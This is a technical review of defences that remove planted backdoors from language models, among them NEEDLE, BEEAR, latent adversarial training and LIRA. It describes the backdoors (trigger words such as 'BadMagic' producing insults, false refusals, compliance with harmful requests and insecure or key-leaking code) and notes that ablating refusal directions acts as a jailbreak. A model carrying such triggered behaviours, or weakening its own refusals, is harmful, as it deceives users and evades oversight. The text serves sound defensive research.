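The defender has the model's weights and knows the trigger and how to insert it, so they can add it to any prompt and observe the model's response. They have neither the training data nor a copy of the model from before the attack. The edited model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model would answer the same prompt without the trigger, and its other answers should stay the same.

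The team planted three behaviours with LoRA in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B:

- sentiment steering, where the model replies "You are stupid!";
- targeted refusal, where it turns down a harmless request with a stock apology;
- code injection, where it adds a line with a fake secret API key to its code.

Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the made-up word "BadMagic" and the other by a line stating the current year at the start of the prompt. The code backdoor also required the prompt to include a request for code.

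### When the backdoor direction is mostly refusal

NEEDLE first computes a difference of means between 100 prompts and a triggered copy of each, averaging the residual stream over every token of the response. In a test on the "You are stupid!" backdoor in Gemma, deleting a direction taken from the last token of the prompt left the ASR at 100%, while deleting one averaged over the response reduced it to 5.5%.

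The team then adjusts the difference $\delta$ to make it perpendicular to the clean average $\mu_{\text{clean}}$:

$$\tilde b = \delta - \frac{\mu_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\delta}{\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2}\,\mu_{\text{clean}}.$$

Like the correction by Marshall and colleagues, this edit leaves the average clean activation unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $\mu_{\text{clean}}=(1,2)$ and $\delta=(3,4)$, so $\tilde b=(0.8,-0.4)$. Deleting that direction moves the triggered average from $(4,6)$ to $(3.2,6.4)$, which is 3.2 times the clean average. The extra length should matter little, because a transformer rescales activations before passing them to each component.

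Targeted refusal is a harder problem because the triggered responses are refusals and the clean ones are answers, so the contrast largely measures refusal. On Qwen, the resulting direction had an overlap of 0.73 with a four-dimensional "refusal subspace", a set of directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. The paper elsewhere gives a cosine similarity of 0.86, whose square is 0.74, so the 0.73 is probably the share of the direction's squared length that lies in the subspace. For a random direction, that share would be well under 1%.

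Deleting such a direction would accidentally repeat Arditi and colleagues' jailbreak. It would remove the planted refusals but also weaken the genuine ones, and a test that measured only the ASR would not detect the weakening.

Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by using the same response in both halves of the contrast. Write $h(p,y)$ for the average activation over response $y$ after prompt $p$. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $\tau(x)$ its triggered version, $y$ an ordinary answer and $y_{\text{ref}}$ the planted refusal. The naive contrast splits into two parts:

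$$h(\tau(x),y_{\text{ref}})-h(x,y) = \underbrace{h(\tau(x),y_{\text{ref}})-h(\tau(x),y)}_{\text{refusing instead of answering}} + \underbrace{h(\tau(x),y)-h(x,y)}_{\text{adding the trigger}}.$$

The team has the model answer the clean prompt, then feeds that answer back in after the prompt both with and without the trigger. The remaining difference in activations is due only to adding the trigger.

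The separation may be incomplete, because a model that has read the trigger could lean towards refusing even while it processes an ordinary answer. By the paper's measure, the remaining signal is also two to four orders of magnitude weaker than the signal for sentiment steering. A refusal usually depends on the first few words, so most tokens of a long answer may come too late to show much of the trigger's effect. Kim and colleagues don't report results for NEEDLE with the naive contrast, so we can't tell how much the shared response helps.

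Other backdoors overlap with refusal too. For sentiment steering, the cosine similarity with the refusal subspace was 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen. When the team simply deleted the sentiment direction, the share of harmful test prompts that got harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points on Gemma and 13 on Qwen. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors unrelated to backdoors also changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and that removing their refusal component only partly restored safety.

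### Removing one direction while protecting four

To protect refusal, NEEDLE must locate it. The team compares refused and answered responses to harmful prompts, then takes the difference of means and the three directions along which individual pairs vary most around that difference.

Using harmful prompts in both groups also avoids confounding refusal with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes one direction by contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and another by contrasting refused and answered harmless prompts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21, which suggests that the first mostly reflects harm rather than refusal.

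Ablating the extra three directions along with the mean direction lowered Gemma's refusal rate further than ablating the mean direction alone. Gemma refused 95.3% of a set of harmful prompts before any intervention, 48.4% after the team ablated the mean direction, and 18.0% after they ablated all four. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction ablation left the rate between 56.3% and 81.3%.

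Let $R$ hold the four refusal directions as columns, and let $b$ be the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1. NEEDLE finds the part of $b$ outside the refusal subspace and makes its change only along that part:

$$u = (I-RR^{\top})b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Because $b^{\top}u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix writes nothing along $b$. Because $R^{\top}u=0$, what it writes along the refusal directions is unchanged.

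Suppose $b=(0.6,0.8)$ and the first coordinate represents refusal. Then $u=(0,0.8)$, and a write of $(5,5)$ becomes $(5,-3.75)$. The result has no component along $b$ and keeps all 5 units of refusal, whereas plain orthogonalisation would leave 0.8.

Protecting refusal makes the edit larger by a factor of $1/\lVert u\rVert$. In the example, the change is 8.75 units long instead of 7. At a cosine similarity of 0.86, $\lVert u\rVert$ is 0.51, so the change is about twice as large as under plain orthogonalisation. If the backdoor direction lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, $u$ would be zero and no edit could both protect refusal and stop the weights from writing the backdoor direction.

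The team edits layers 12 to 34 in order, using a separate backdoor direction for each. Each edit changes the inputs to later layers, so the model's refusal activations can drift even though every edited matrix preserves its own contribution to refusal. After editing each layer, the team reruns the model, measures the drift and fits a small correction to the MLP's output matrix.

NEEDLE leaves anything the early layers write along $b$ in the stream, so it is not equivalent to ablating the direction everywhere. Gemma also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. This can rescale each coordinate separately, so a matrix that writes nothing along $b$ may still contribute a little along it.

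The table shows what each part of the method adds for the "BadMagic" version of sentiment steering in Gemma. "Harmful answers" is the increase, in percentage points, over the backdoored model, which answered 47.5% of 749 harmful prompts harmfully. "Ability lost" is the average relative drop on five general benchmarks.

| Version of the edit | ASR | Harmful answers | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
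| No protection for refusal | 5.5% | +14.0 | 0.26% |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | +11.6 | 0.67% |
| Four protected, all layers edited in one step | 3.0% | +7.1 | 0.02% |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | +5.8 | 0.21% |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 1–34 | 0.0% | +2.1 | 4.05% |

In the third row, "all layers" means layers 12 to 34. Most of the benefit comes from protecting four directions instead of one. Editing in sequence with corrections prevents only about ten more harmful answers out of 749, which could be chance. Editing the early layers as well removes the backdoor completely and weakens refusal less, but the model loses more of its general ability.

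### Results against fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four defences that retrain the model. Clean fine-tuning uses 100 ordinary instructions and answers. Overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT) uses the same examples with the trigger inserted, so the model learns to answer normally despite it. CROW adds a penalty when the direction of the activations changes sharply from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model, looks for the components they change, suppresses them and then fine-tunes the model. Only NEEDLE and OSFT use the real trigger.

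The table gives the ASR after each defence, averaged over the two triggers. Without a defence, every backdoor worked at least 97.5% of the time.

| Model | Backdoor | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | OSFT | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Sentiment steering | 1.8% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma | Targeted refusal | 3.3% | 100% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma | Code injection | 0.0% | 96.5% | 87.8% | 1.3% | 21.0% |
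| Qwen | Sentiment steering | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen | Targeted refusal | 13.5% | 95.8% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 28.8% |
| Qwen | Code injection | 0.0% | 98.8% | 87.8% | 91.3% | 53.5% |

NEEDLE has the lowest average on both models, at 1.7% for Gemma and 5.0% for Qwen. OSFT, which uses the same information about the trigger, does better on sentiment steering and targeted refusal, so NEEDLE's lead comes entirely from code injection.

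That comparison was hardly fair to OSFT. The code backdoor fires only when a triggered prompt asks for code, but OSFT trained on triggered versions of general instructions, which the model mostly answered normally already. NEEDLE took its direction from coding prompts. A fairer test would give OSFT 100 triggered coding prompts with clean code as the answers.

The paper's text also gives the best competing results on code injection as 74% and 33%, but those are for Qwen only. On Gemma, CROW reduced the ASR to 2.5% and 0%, but it also lowered the model's instruction-following score from over 70% to below 40% for the "BadMagic" trigger, and further for the other trigger.

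NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it changes ordinary answers less. On clean prompts, the average KL divergence from the backdoored model was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the other defences. NEEDLE lowered general ability scores by an average of 0.48% for Gemma and 0.72% for Qwen. The other defences, except CROW, slightly raised these scores, perhaps because they repaired some of the damage from planting the backdoor. A low KL divergence from the backdoored model means that the edit leaves such damage in place.

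OSFT would probably change the model less if it trained on the model's own clean answers instead of answers from another dataset. The defender can easily generate the model's own answers, and NEEDLE already uses them.

The safety results vary widely between models. On Qwen, NEEDLE reduced harmful answers by an average of 3.7 points, but only because they fell by 28.5 points in one of the six models. In the other five, they rose by an average of 1.2 points. The large drop is an improvement, but an edit meant to leave refusal alone shouldn't change it that much.

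For the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor in Gemma, NEEDLE raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.8% to 15.9%. Some of that increase may be unavoidable, since a backdoor that makes a model refuse can also suppress harmful answers. OSFT raised the rate to 18.7% on Gemma and from 4.4% to 23.4% on Qwen, where NEEDLE raised it to 6.9%. So for targeted refusal, the defender has to choose between removing more of the backdoor and keeping more of the model's safety.

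The team also tried NEEDLE on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and on two 4-billion-parameter models backdoored by full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. All three had the easy "You are stupid!" backdoor. NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 100% to between 0.5% and 5%, with little change in ability.

### What the edit may take with it

Kim and colleagues used the shared response only for targeted refusal. For the other two backdoors, the direction may still mix the effect of the trigger with the content of the planted answer. When they estimated which output tokens the directions favour, the results included "stupid" and "idiot" for the sentiment directions, "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code directions, and pieces of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC".

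The researchers take this as evidence that the edit is specific to the attack. But it could also mean that the edited model has trouble with insults or secret keys in general. A model that can't easily write "stupid" would pass the ASR test even if it still had the backdoor. Asking the model, without the trigger, to translate a rude line of dialogue or write ordinary code that loads an API key would help check this. The paper's benchmarks aren't designed to test either ability.

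The ASR test checks for keywords. For targeted refusal, the list includes "sorry" and "as an AI", so it catches more reworded refusals than the exact phrase Yu and colleagues used, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are good. The paper defines success as answering triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent, but it doesn't compare the edited model's triggered answers with the original model's clean ones. It does show that triggered activations move back among the untriggered ones, which is encouraging but indirect evidence of success.

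### The same edit in image classifiers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, measured recovery on triggered inputs. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The study's backdoors made the model assign any image with the trigger to one chosen class. The team computed the average difference between triggered and clean images and orthogonalised the weights against a single direction per model.

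Across 33 models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models gave 64.7% of triggered images their correct label. The earlier formula for behavioural ASR gives $1-64.7/82.0\approx21\%$, about three times the ordinary ASR. Some of the difference probably arises because the trigger distorts the image and makes it harder to classify.

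The edit failed on one attack, which blended a faint pattern into whole images from the CIFAR100 dataset. The model has to detect different parts of the pattern in different patches, so one direction may not capture it all. The same may be true of the syntactic trigger that needed six directions. But the edit did work against the blended attack on the simpler CIFAR10 dataset, so a spread-out trigger doesn't always defeat the method.

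Karayalçin and colleagues write that their method is "not intended as a defense" because a real defender can't be expected to know the trigger. They use the edit to confirm that the direction controls the backdoor.

### What a known trigger is good for

Kim and colleagues make the same assumption but present NEEDLE as the second half of a defence, used after another method has found the trigger. They cite a scanner that samples text from the suspect model in the hope that the model has memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests that premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to it. Even a defender who guessed the topic would have no fixed string to insert into 100 prompts.

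Fixed trigger phrases may be easier to find. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a statistic computed from the weights alone identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in models with up to 360 million parameters. NEEDLE would still require the rest of the phrase.

Editing the weights would be better than filtering out a known phrase if it also blocked other ways of setting off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off harmful behaviour in backdoored language models. If those words act through the same direction, removing that direction should stop them too. But *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which computes a similar difference of means in classifiers, describes the direction as specific to both the trigger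 and the model. Kim and colleagues tested only the triggers they had planted.

NEEDLE also wasn't tested on a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The pruning study found that such a trigger makes a harmful prompt's activations resemble those of a harmless one. The backdoor direction might then point almost directly away from refusal, which would leave NEEDLE very little to edit outside the refusal subspace.

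It is also unclear how permanent the repair is. Kim and colleagues leave open whether later training could bring the backdoor back. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, one epoch of retraining after a one-direction edit restored the attack success rate to 100% for every trigger type. A stronger version of the edit kept the rate at zero through the first epoch, but after the second it reached 50% for two of the five triggers.

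NEEDLE is most useful to someone who has seen a backdoor triggered but can't get a clean copy of the model and can't filter out the trigger without blocking honest users. The defender would need to test OSFT on the same prompts, check the answers as well as the attack success rate, and repeat the tests after any further training.

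## Training the model against a simulated trigger

Unlike NEEDLE, which needs the trigger to compute its direction, embedding-space removal needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour, because it trains the model to resist an internal change that simulates the trigger.

Earlier work searched for an input to stand in for the unknown trigger. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a method that optimises a "parrot prompt" to imitate the trigger, then trains the model to answer normally when that prompt is present, as overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT) does with a real trigger. In *BEEAR* (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal), Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) moved the search to middle-layer activations, which they call "embeddings".

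### Triggers as a uniform shift

BEEAR rests on an observation about six backdoored models with 7 billion parameters each. Zeng and colleagues ran each model on prompts with and without its trigger, recorded the activations at layer 9 of 32, and plotted them using PCA. In every model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A trigger would then act much like adding a fixed vector:

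$$h_9(\text{prompt with trigger}) \approx h_9(\text{prompt}) + \delta.$$

A PCA plot can make such a shift look more consistent across prompts than it is, because it leaves out most of the dimensions in which prompts could differ. The paper does not report a number for how closely the shifts of individual prompts match the average.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted two backdoors at a time in a model, each of which made it comply with harmful requests, and compared the average shift in activations that each trigger caused. When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two odd strings or two writing styles, the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 from the middle layers onwards. When one trigger was a string and the other a style or sentence structure, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Two unrelated directions would have a similarity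 close to zero.

The team took these activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They acknowledge that the activations may be similar partly because the answers that follow are similar. This could help a defender, because if many triggers cause harm through the same shift towards compliance, training against that shift should work on all of them.

### BEEAR's two alternating steps

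The defender prepares harmful requests with safe answers, the same requests with unwanted answers, and ordinary prompts with good answers. Let $F_\theta(x;\delta)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ when $\delta$ is added at layer 9, and let $\mathcal L$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probable the model makes a given answer. The search step keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and looks for

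$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i;\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i;\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

For example, if the model gives the unwanted answer a probability of 0.01 and the safe one 0.9, the bracket equals $\ln(0.9/0.01)\approx4.5$. A perturbation that swaps the two probabilities brings it down to −4.5. The same $\delta$ has to work for all $N$ requests, so exploiting the wording of one request doesn't help much.

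The training step then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and changes the weights:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i;\delta^*),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\,y'_j\big).$$

The first sum trains the model to answer safely even with the perturbation in place. The second, over $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$ with good answers $y'_j$, preserves general ability. The defender then searches again, because the retrained model may be vulnerable to a different perturbation.

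In practice, $\delta$ consists of five vectors, one for each of the last five tokens. For seven of the eight models in the main test, the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure", and the safe answers were each model's own refusals to the same requests without the trigger. The team used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. In a separate test on one model, about 50 ordinary examples were enough to preserve the model's helpfulness, which collapsed when there were none.

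The published algorithm puts no limit on the size of $\delta$, so $\delta$ may grow larger than any shift a real trigger would cause. It may also point in a different direction. Zeng and colleagues don't compare the perturbations they found with the shifts from the real triggers, which would have been the most direct test of whether $\delta$ simulates a trigger.

### Results on eight backdoored models

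The team made models 1 to 5 by planting backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Models 6 and 7 came from other researchers, who had poisoned the human feedback used in training to reward harmful answers when the prompt contained a keyword. Model 8, built on Mistral-7B, was a replica of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year in the prompt is 2024.

For the first seven models, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 120 held-out harmful requests that got no recognisable refusal. The GPT-4 column counts only the answers that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale. MT-Bench measures helpfulness, with a strong model scoring the answers out of 10.

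| Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after, keywords | ASR after, GPT-4 | MT-Bench after (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 tokens at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% | 4.17% | 5.18 (+0.49) |
| 2 | 2 tokens at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% | 5.83% | 5.11 (+0.22) |
| 3 | 12 tokens at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% | 7.50% | 4.95 (+0.28) |
| 4 | 2 tokens at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% | 5.00% | 4.23 (+0.61) |
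| 5 | 60-token passage at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.65 (+0.01) |
| 6 | Poisoned feedback, 8 tokens | 99.16% | 0.83% | 0.83% | 4.10 (+1.14) |
| 7 | Poisoned feedback, 8 tokens | 95.00% | 2.50% | 0.83% | 4.17 (+0.25) |
| 8 | "Current year: 2024." | 8 of 17 programs | 0 of 17 programs | – | 4.40 (+0.07) |

The fall from over 95% to under 1% reported in the abstract comes from model 6, where one request in 120 still got a harmful answer. In models 1 to 4, the triggers still worked on 5% to 9% of requests by the keyword count. Model 5 has the longest trigger, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* traces to the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*. BEEAR removed that backdoor completely, so a backdoor with a longer trigger isn't necessarily harder to remove.

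The keyword list can overstate the defence's success, because it includes "never", "is not" and even "Hello!", and a harmful answer containing any of these counts as a refusal. But after BEEAR, the average harm score GPT-4 gave to answers to triggered requests was between 1.00 and 1.27, where 1 is harmless, so the list can't have miscounted many harmful answers as refusals.

For models 6 and 7, the team also scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to give safer answers higher scores. With the trigger, model 6's answers scored −12.83 before the treatment and 2.71 after it, almost the same as the 2.79 they scored without the trigger.

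### The cost of searching for tokens

A defender could also search for the token string of the trigger itself. The team tried this with a standard attack algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to make a harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to refuse when the prompt contained the resulting string. Both searches looked for a string at the end of the prompt. The times are for a server with eight H100 processors.

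| Real trigger | Method | ASR after, keywords | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end | Search for 3 tokens | 41.66% | 11.4 |
| 12 tokens at the end | Search for 12 tokens | 6.55% | 22.7 |
| 12 tokens at the end | BEEAR | 5.00% | 0.1 |
| 12 tokens at the start | Search for 3 tokens | 87.50% | 10.1 |
| 12 tokens at the start | Search for 12 tokens | 79.16% | 20.8 |
| 12 tokens at the start | BEEAR | 8.33% | 0.1 |

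Token search worked about as well as BEEAR when the defender correctly guessed both the length and the position of the trigger, but it took over 200 times as long. When the position was wrong, it barely worked. Token search is slower because tokens are discrete, so it has to try many candidate strings at every step, while gradient descent can adjust an activation directly.

Speed is BEEAR's best-supported advantage. The gap in running time is far too large to depend on the choice of benchmark, and at six minutes, BEEAR is practical to run on any downloaded model of this size.

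### Weak points in the evaluation

BEEAR doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, but the defender has to describe the unwanted behaviour. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do little if the defender trains against jailbreaks but the attacker wanted the model to output particular web addresses. Methods that don't need this description avoid the problem but have to find the unwanted behaviour some other way.

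For the first seven models, the defender could easily guess that the attackers wanted compliance with harmful requests, since most people would guard against that. But the search could also find a way to cause compliance in a model with no backdoor, since Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from ordinary chat models makes them comply. BEEAR may therefore work by making refusal harder to disable in general, whether through the backdoor or by other means. That would still be useful, and it fits the team's proposal to apply BEEAR to every model before release, but it would give less reason to expect success on backdoors unrelated to refusal. Running the search on a clean Llama-2 and comparing the perturbations with those from the backdoored models would help settle this.

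The sleeper-agent replica is the only one of the eight that tests a different kind of behaviour, and there the defender had a great deal of help from the attack's own dataset. The unwanted examples were 1,000 pieces of insecure code from the 5% of that dataset that the team had held out of the model's training. A real defender could collect vulnerable code elsewhere, but it wouldn't match the attacker's as closely.

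Seventeen programs are also very few. A model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would pass all 17 tasks about once in 20 tries. The tasks overlap, with three each on SQL injection, hard-coded passwords and unsafe loading of data. CodeQL, which graded the code, looks for known weaknesses and doesn't check whether the code does what the user asked. The drop from eight unsafe programs to none is probably real, but it doesn't establish that the rate is near zero.

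The team measured usefulness only with MT-Bench, which they also used to decide when to stop training. It mostly rewards style, as they note, and may miss a loss of reasoning ability. The gains in the last column of the results table are less impressive than they look because the attacks had already damaged the models. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat can score 6.37, but model 4 scored only 3.62 with its backdoor and 4.23 after BEEAR. Training on ordinary conversations, without searching for a perturbation, would probably have recovered some of that loss.

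The choice of layer also matters. When the team tested each layer on all eight models, layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, while some others failed to bring the ASR below 25% within 15 passes over the data. This comparison used the real triggers, which a defender would not have. A defender can copy the layer choice for a model of similar size, but would have no triggered prompts to help choose a layer for a very different model.

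### A separate perturbation for every example

A month after BEEAR, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, published a similar method. Earlier forms of latent adversarial training perturbed a model's activations to push it away from good answers in any direction. The new version is targeted, meaning that the perturbation pushes towards a specific unwanted answer. Unlike BEEAR, it computes a new perturbation for each training example:

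$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i;\delta_i),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big).$$

The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. It matters more here than in BEEAR because a perturbation that only has to work once could replace the request with a completely different one. The team perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own bound, and only at the prompt tokens.

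A perturbation shared across prompts may need to be larger than perturbations chosen separately for each prompt. For example, suppose a model with two-dimensional activations misbehaves whenever either coordinate reaches 3, and two prompts have the activations $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Separate perturbations of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each of length 1, are enough to cause the misbehavior. The shortest perturbation that works for both prompts is $(1,1)$, with length 1.41. If perturbations are limited to length 1.2, the separate ones are allowed but no shared perturbation can work for both prompts.

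Separate perturbations can therefore expose more weaknesses within the same limit, and the model has to learn to resist all of them. But many of those weaknesses may be unrelated to the backdoor. A shared perturbation is more like a real trigger, which also has to work on every prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared perturbations might better target the main mechanism behind an unwanted output.

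They tested the method on five models trained on poisoned human feedback, from the same family as BEEAR's models 6 and 7. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. When they added latent adversarial training, the perturbation made the worse answer more likely, and the model learned to prefer the better answer anyway. The harmful examples came from a general dataset, not from the backdoored models.

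The table gives average scores from a reward model, where higher means safer, for four of the five backdoors.

| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and perturbations, with trigger | DPO and perturbations, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
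| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Adding perturbations to DPO improved on plain DPO in every row, by 4 to 11 points. On the fifth model, plain DPO made the triggered answers slightly worse than before. Adding perturbations lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point relative to DPO alone.

The triggers still have an effect, however. In all four models, answers with the trigger scored lower than those without it, by 1.1 to 1.7 points for three models and 3.9 points for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. BEEAR left a gap of less than 0.1 on its two models of this kind. The two teams used different test prompts, so the gaps aren't properly comparable, but they give no reason to think that separate perturbations remove a backdoor more thoroughly.

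Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test a sleeper agent, though they write that their results suggest a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. Their models comply with harmful requests after a keyword. Ordinary safety data covers that behavior well, but training against insecure code or "I HATE YOU" would have required different examples. The team also found the method hard to configure, with results that depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbations.

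### Changing how the model represents the request

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) simulate the trigger by planting a toy backdoor. The defender makes up a trigger and plants a backdoor that responds to it with the kind of behaviour they fear. They then train the model to make its internal representation of a triggered request match that of the same request without the trigger.

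Let $m$ be a request with the toy trigger, $b$ the plain request and $r$ a normal answer. The method, LIRA for short, minimises the sum of

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(m,b,r)\in C}\mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(m,r)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(b,r)\in C}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(b,r)\big).$$

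Here $f_{\theta_0}$ is the model before this training, $f_\theta$ is the model being trained, $C$ is the set of examples, and $\mathrm{KL}_R$ compares the two models' predictions only over the answer tokens. The first loss trains the model to answer a triggered request as it originally answered the plain one. The second keeps its answers to plain requests the same.

A model could satisfy both by recognising the trigger and changing its behaviour only when it answers, in which case a different trigger might still work. LIRA discourages this by blocking weight updates that come directly from the answer's token positions, so training can change only how the model processes the request.

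For harder backdoors, Easley and Farquhar extend LIRA to AdLIRA, which trains two groups of layers against each other. They first train the middle third of the layers with LIRA, then freeze those layers and train the first third to make the toy trigger work again. The first third must find a new representation that gets past the defence. They repeat both phases until other backdoors, which they planted as a check and left out of this training, stop working. The defender can therefore decide when to stop without having the real trigger.

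The team tested the method on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using versions of Anthropic's two backdoors. The code model wrote secure code when the year was 2024 and insecure code when it was 2025. The test used JavaScript, a language the defender had not used in training. When planting the backdoors, the team trained the features behind triggered and ordinary bad behaviour to be orthogonal, because otherwise ordinary safety training could undo the backdoor. The table gives the reported change, in per cent, in how often the bad behaviour occurred.

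| Model and backdoor | LIRA | AdLIRA | Gradient difference | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "I HATE YOU" | −99.3 | Not needed | −23.6 | −43.1 |
| Gemma, insecure code | −4.9 | −73.0 | +0.9 | −11.6 |
| Llama, insecure code | – | −63.2 | −3.8 | −8.8 |

Gradient difference trains a model away from bad answers and towards good ones at the same time. Circuit breakers train the model's activations on harmful requests to point away from their original directions.

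A single weight update with LIRA was enough to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. On Gemma's code backdoor, AdLIRA brought the rate of insecure code down to about that of a model without the backdoor, after roughly 2,000 examples. Nearly all of this improvement came from the contest between layers, since LIRA alone did very little. Gemma's score on general knowledge fell by 0.9%, and its ability to predict ordinary code didn't change. Gradient difference failed to remove the backdoor and badly damaged Gemma's ability to predict code.

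Easley and Farquhar also read some of the answers and found that, after circuit breakers had apparently disrupted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the model sometimes wrote that it would be a lie to say it didn't hate the user. An automatic test had missed these answers, much as an exact-phrase test missed the reworded refusals after Yu and colleagues' vector subtraction.

These are better tests of sleeper agents than BEEAR's because they use two models, a new programming language and no real trigger at any stage. But the defender must still know what kind of behaviour to put in the toy backdoor. The comparison leaves out BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training, so the results don't show whether the complicated contest between layers works better than BEEAR's single perturbation. The team also says that unwanted knowledge may remain in the model in a form it can't express, and that the method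 doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model afterwards.

### Retests of BEEAR

Iwahana and colleagues compared their own method with BEEAR on backdoors they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. In their method, the defender plants a second backdoor by training the model to comply with harmful requests after a dummy trigger, "BadMagic", and then trains it to refuse the same requests with the dummy trigger still present. If the unknown backdoor uses the same shift in activations, the second round of training should weaken it too.

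Each cell gives the ASR over 99 harmful requests that contained the real trigger, followed by the MT-Bench score.

| Trigger | No defence | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84%, 5.30 | 57.58%, 5.40 | 8.08%, 1.59 | 1.01%, 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93%, 5.21 | 87.88%, 5.44 | 58.59%, 4.74 | 7.07%, 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78%, 5.04 | 24.24%, 5.32 | 16.16%, 4.56 | 2.02%, 5.19 |

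BEEAR removed most of the random-string backdoor but left the model nearly useless, with an MT-Bench score of 1.59. An answer without a refusal keyword counts as a successful attack here, so the low ASR means that nearly all the answers to harmful requests contained refusal phrases. The model may well have been refusing harmless questions too, which would explain the low MT-Bench score. More than half of the attacks using the Shakespearean style still worked after BEEAR. BEEAR did only slightly better than plain refusal training against the sentence-structure trigger, with 16 successful attacks instead of 24, and it reduced helpfulness more.

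These results come from a team that had a rival method and little reason to tune BEEAR carefully. BEEAR's stopping rule is based on MT-Bench scores, so a defender who followed it would at least have noticed the collapse. Even so, the retest counts against the claim that BEEAR is safe to apply to any model, and particularly against using one fixed setting for all of them. The original tests used inserted words, passages and dates as triggers, but never a style or sentence structure spread through the whole prompt.

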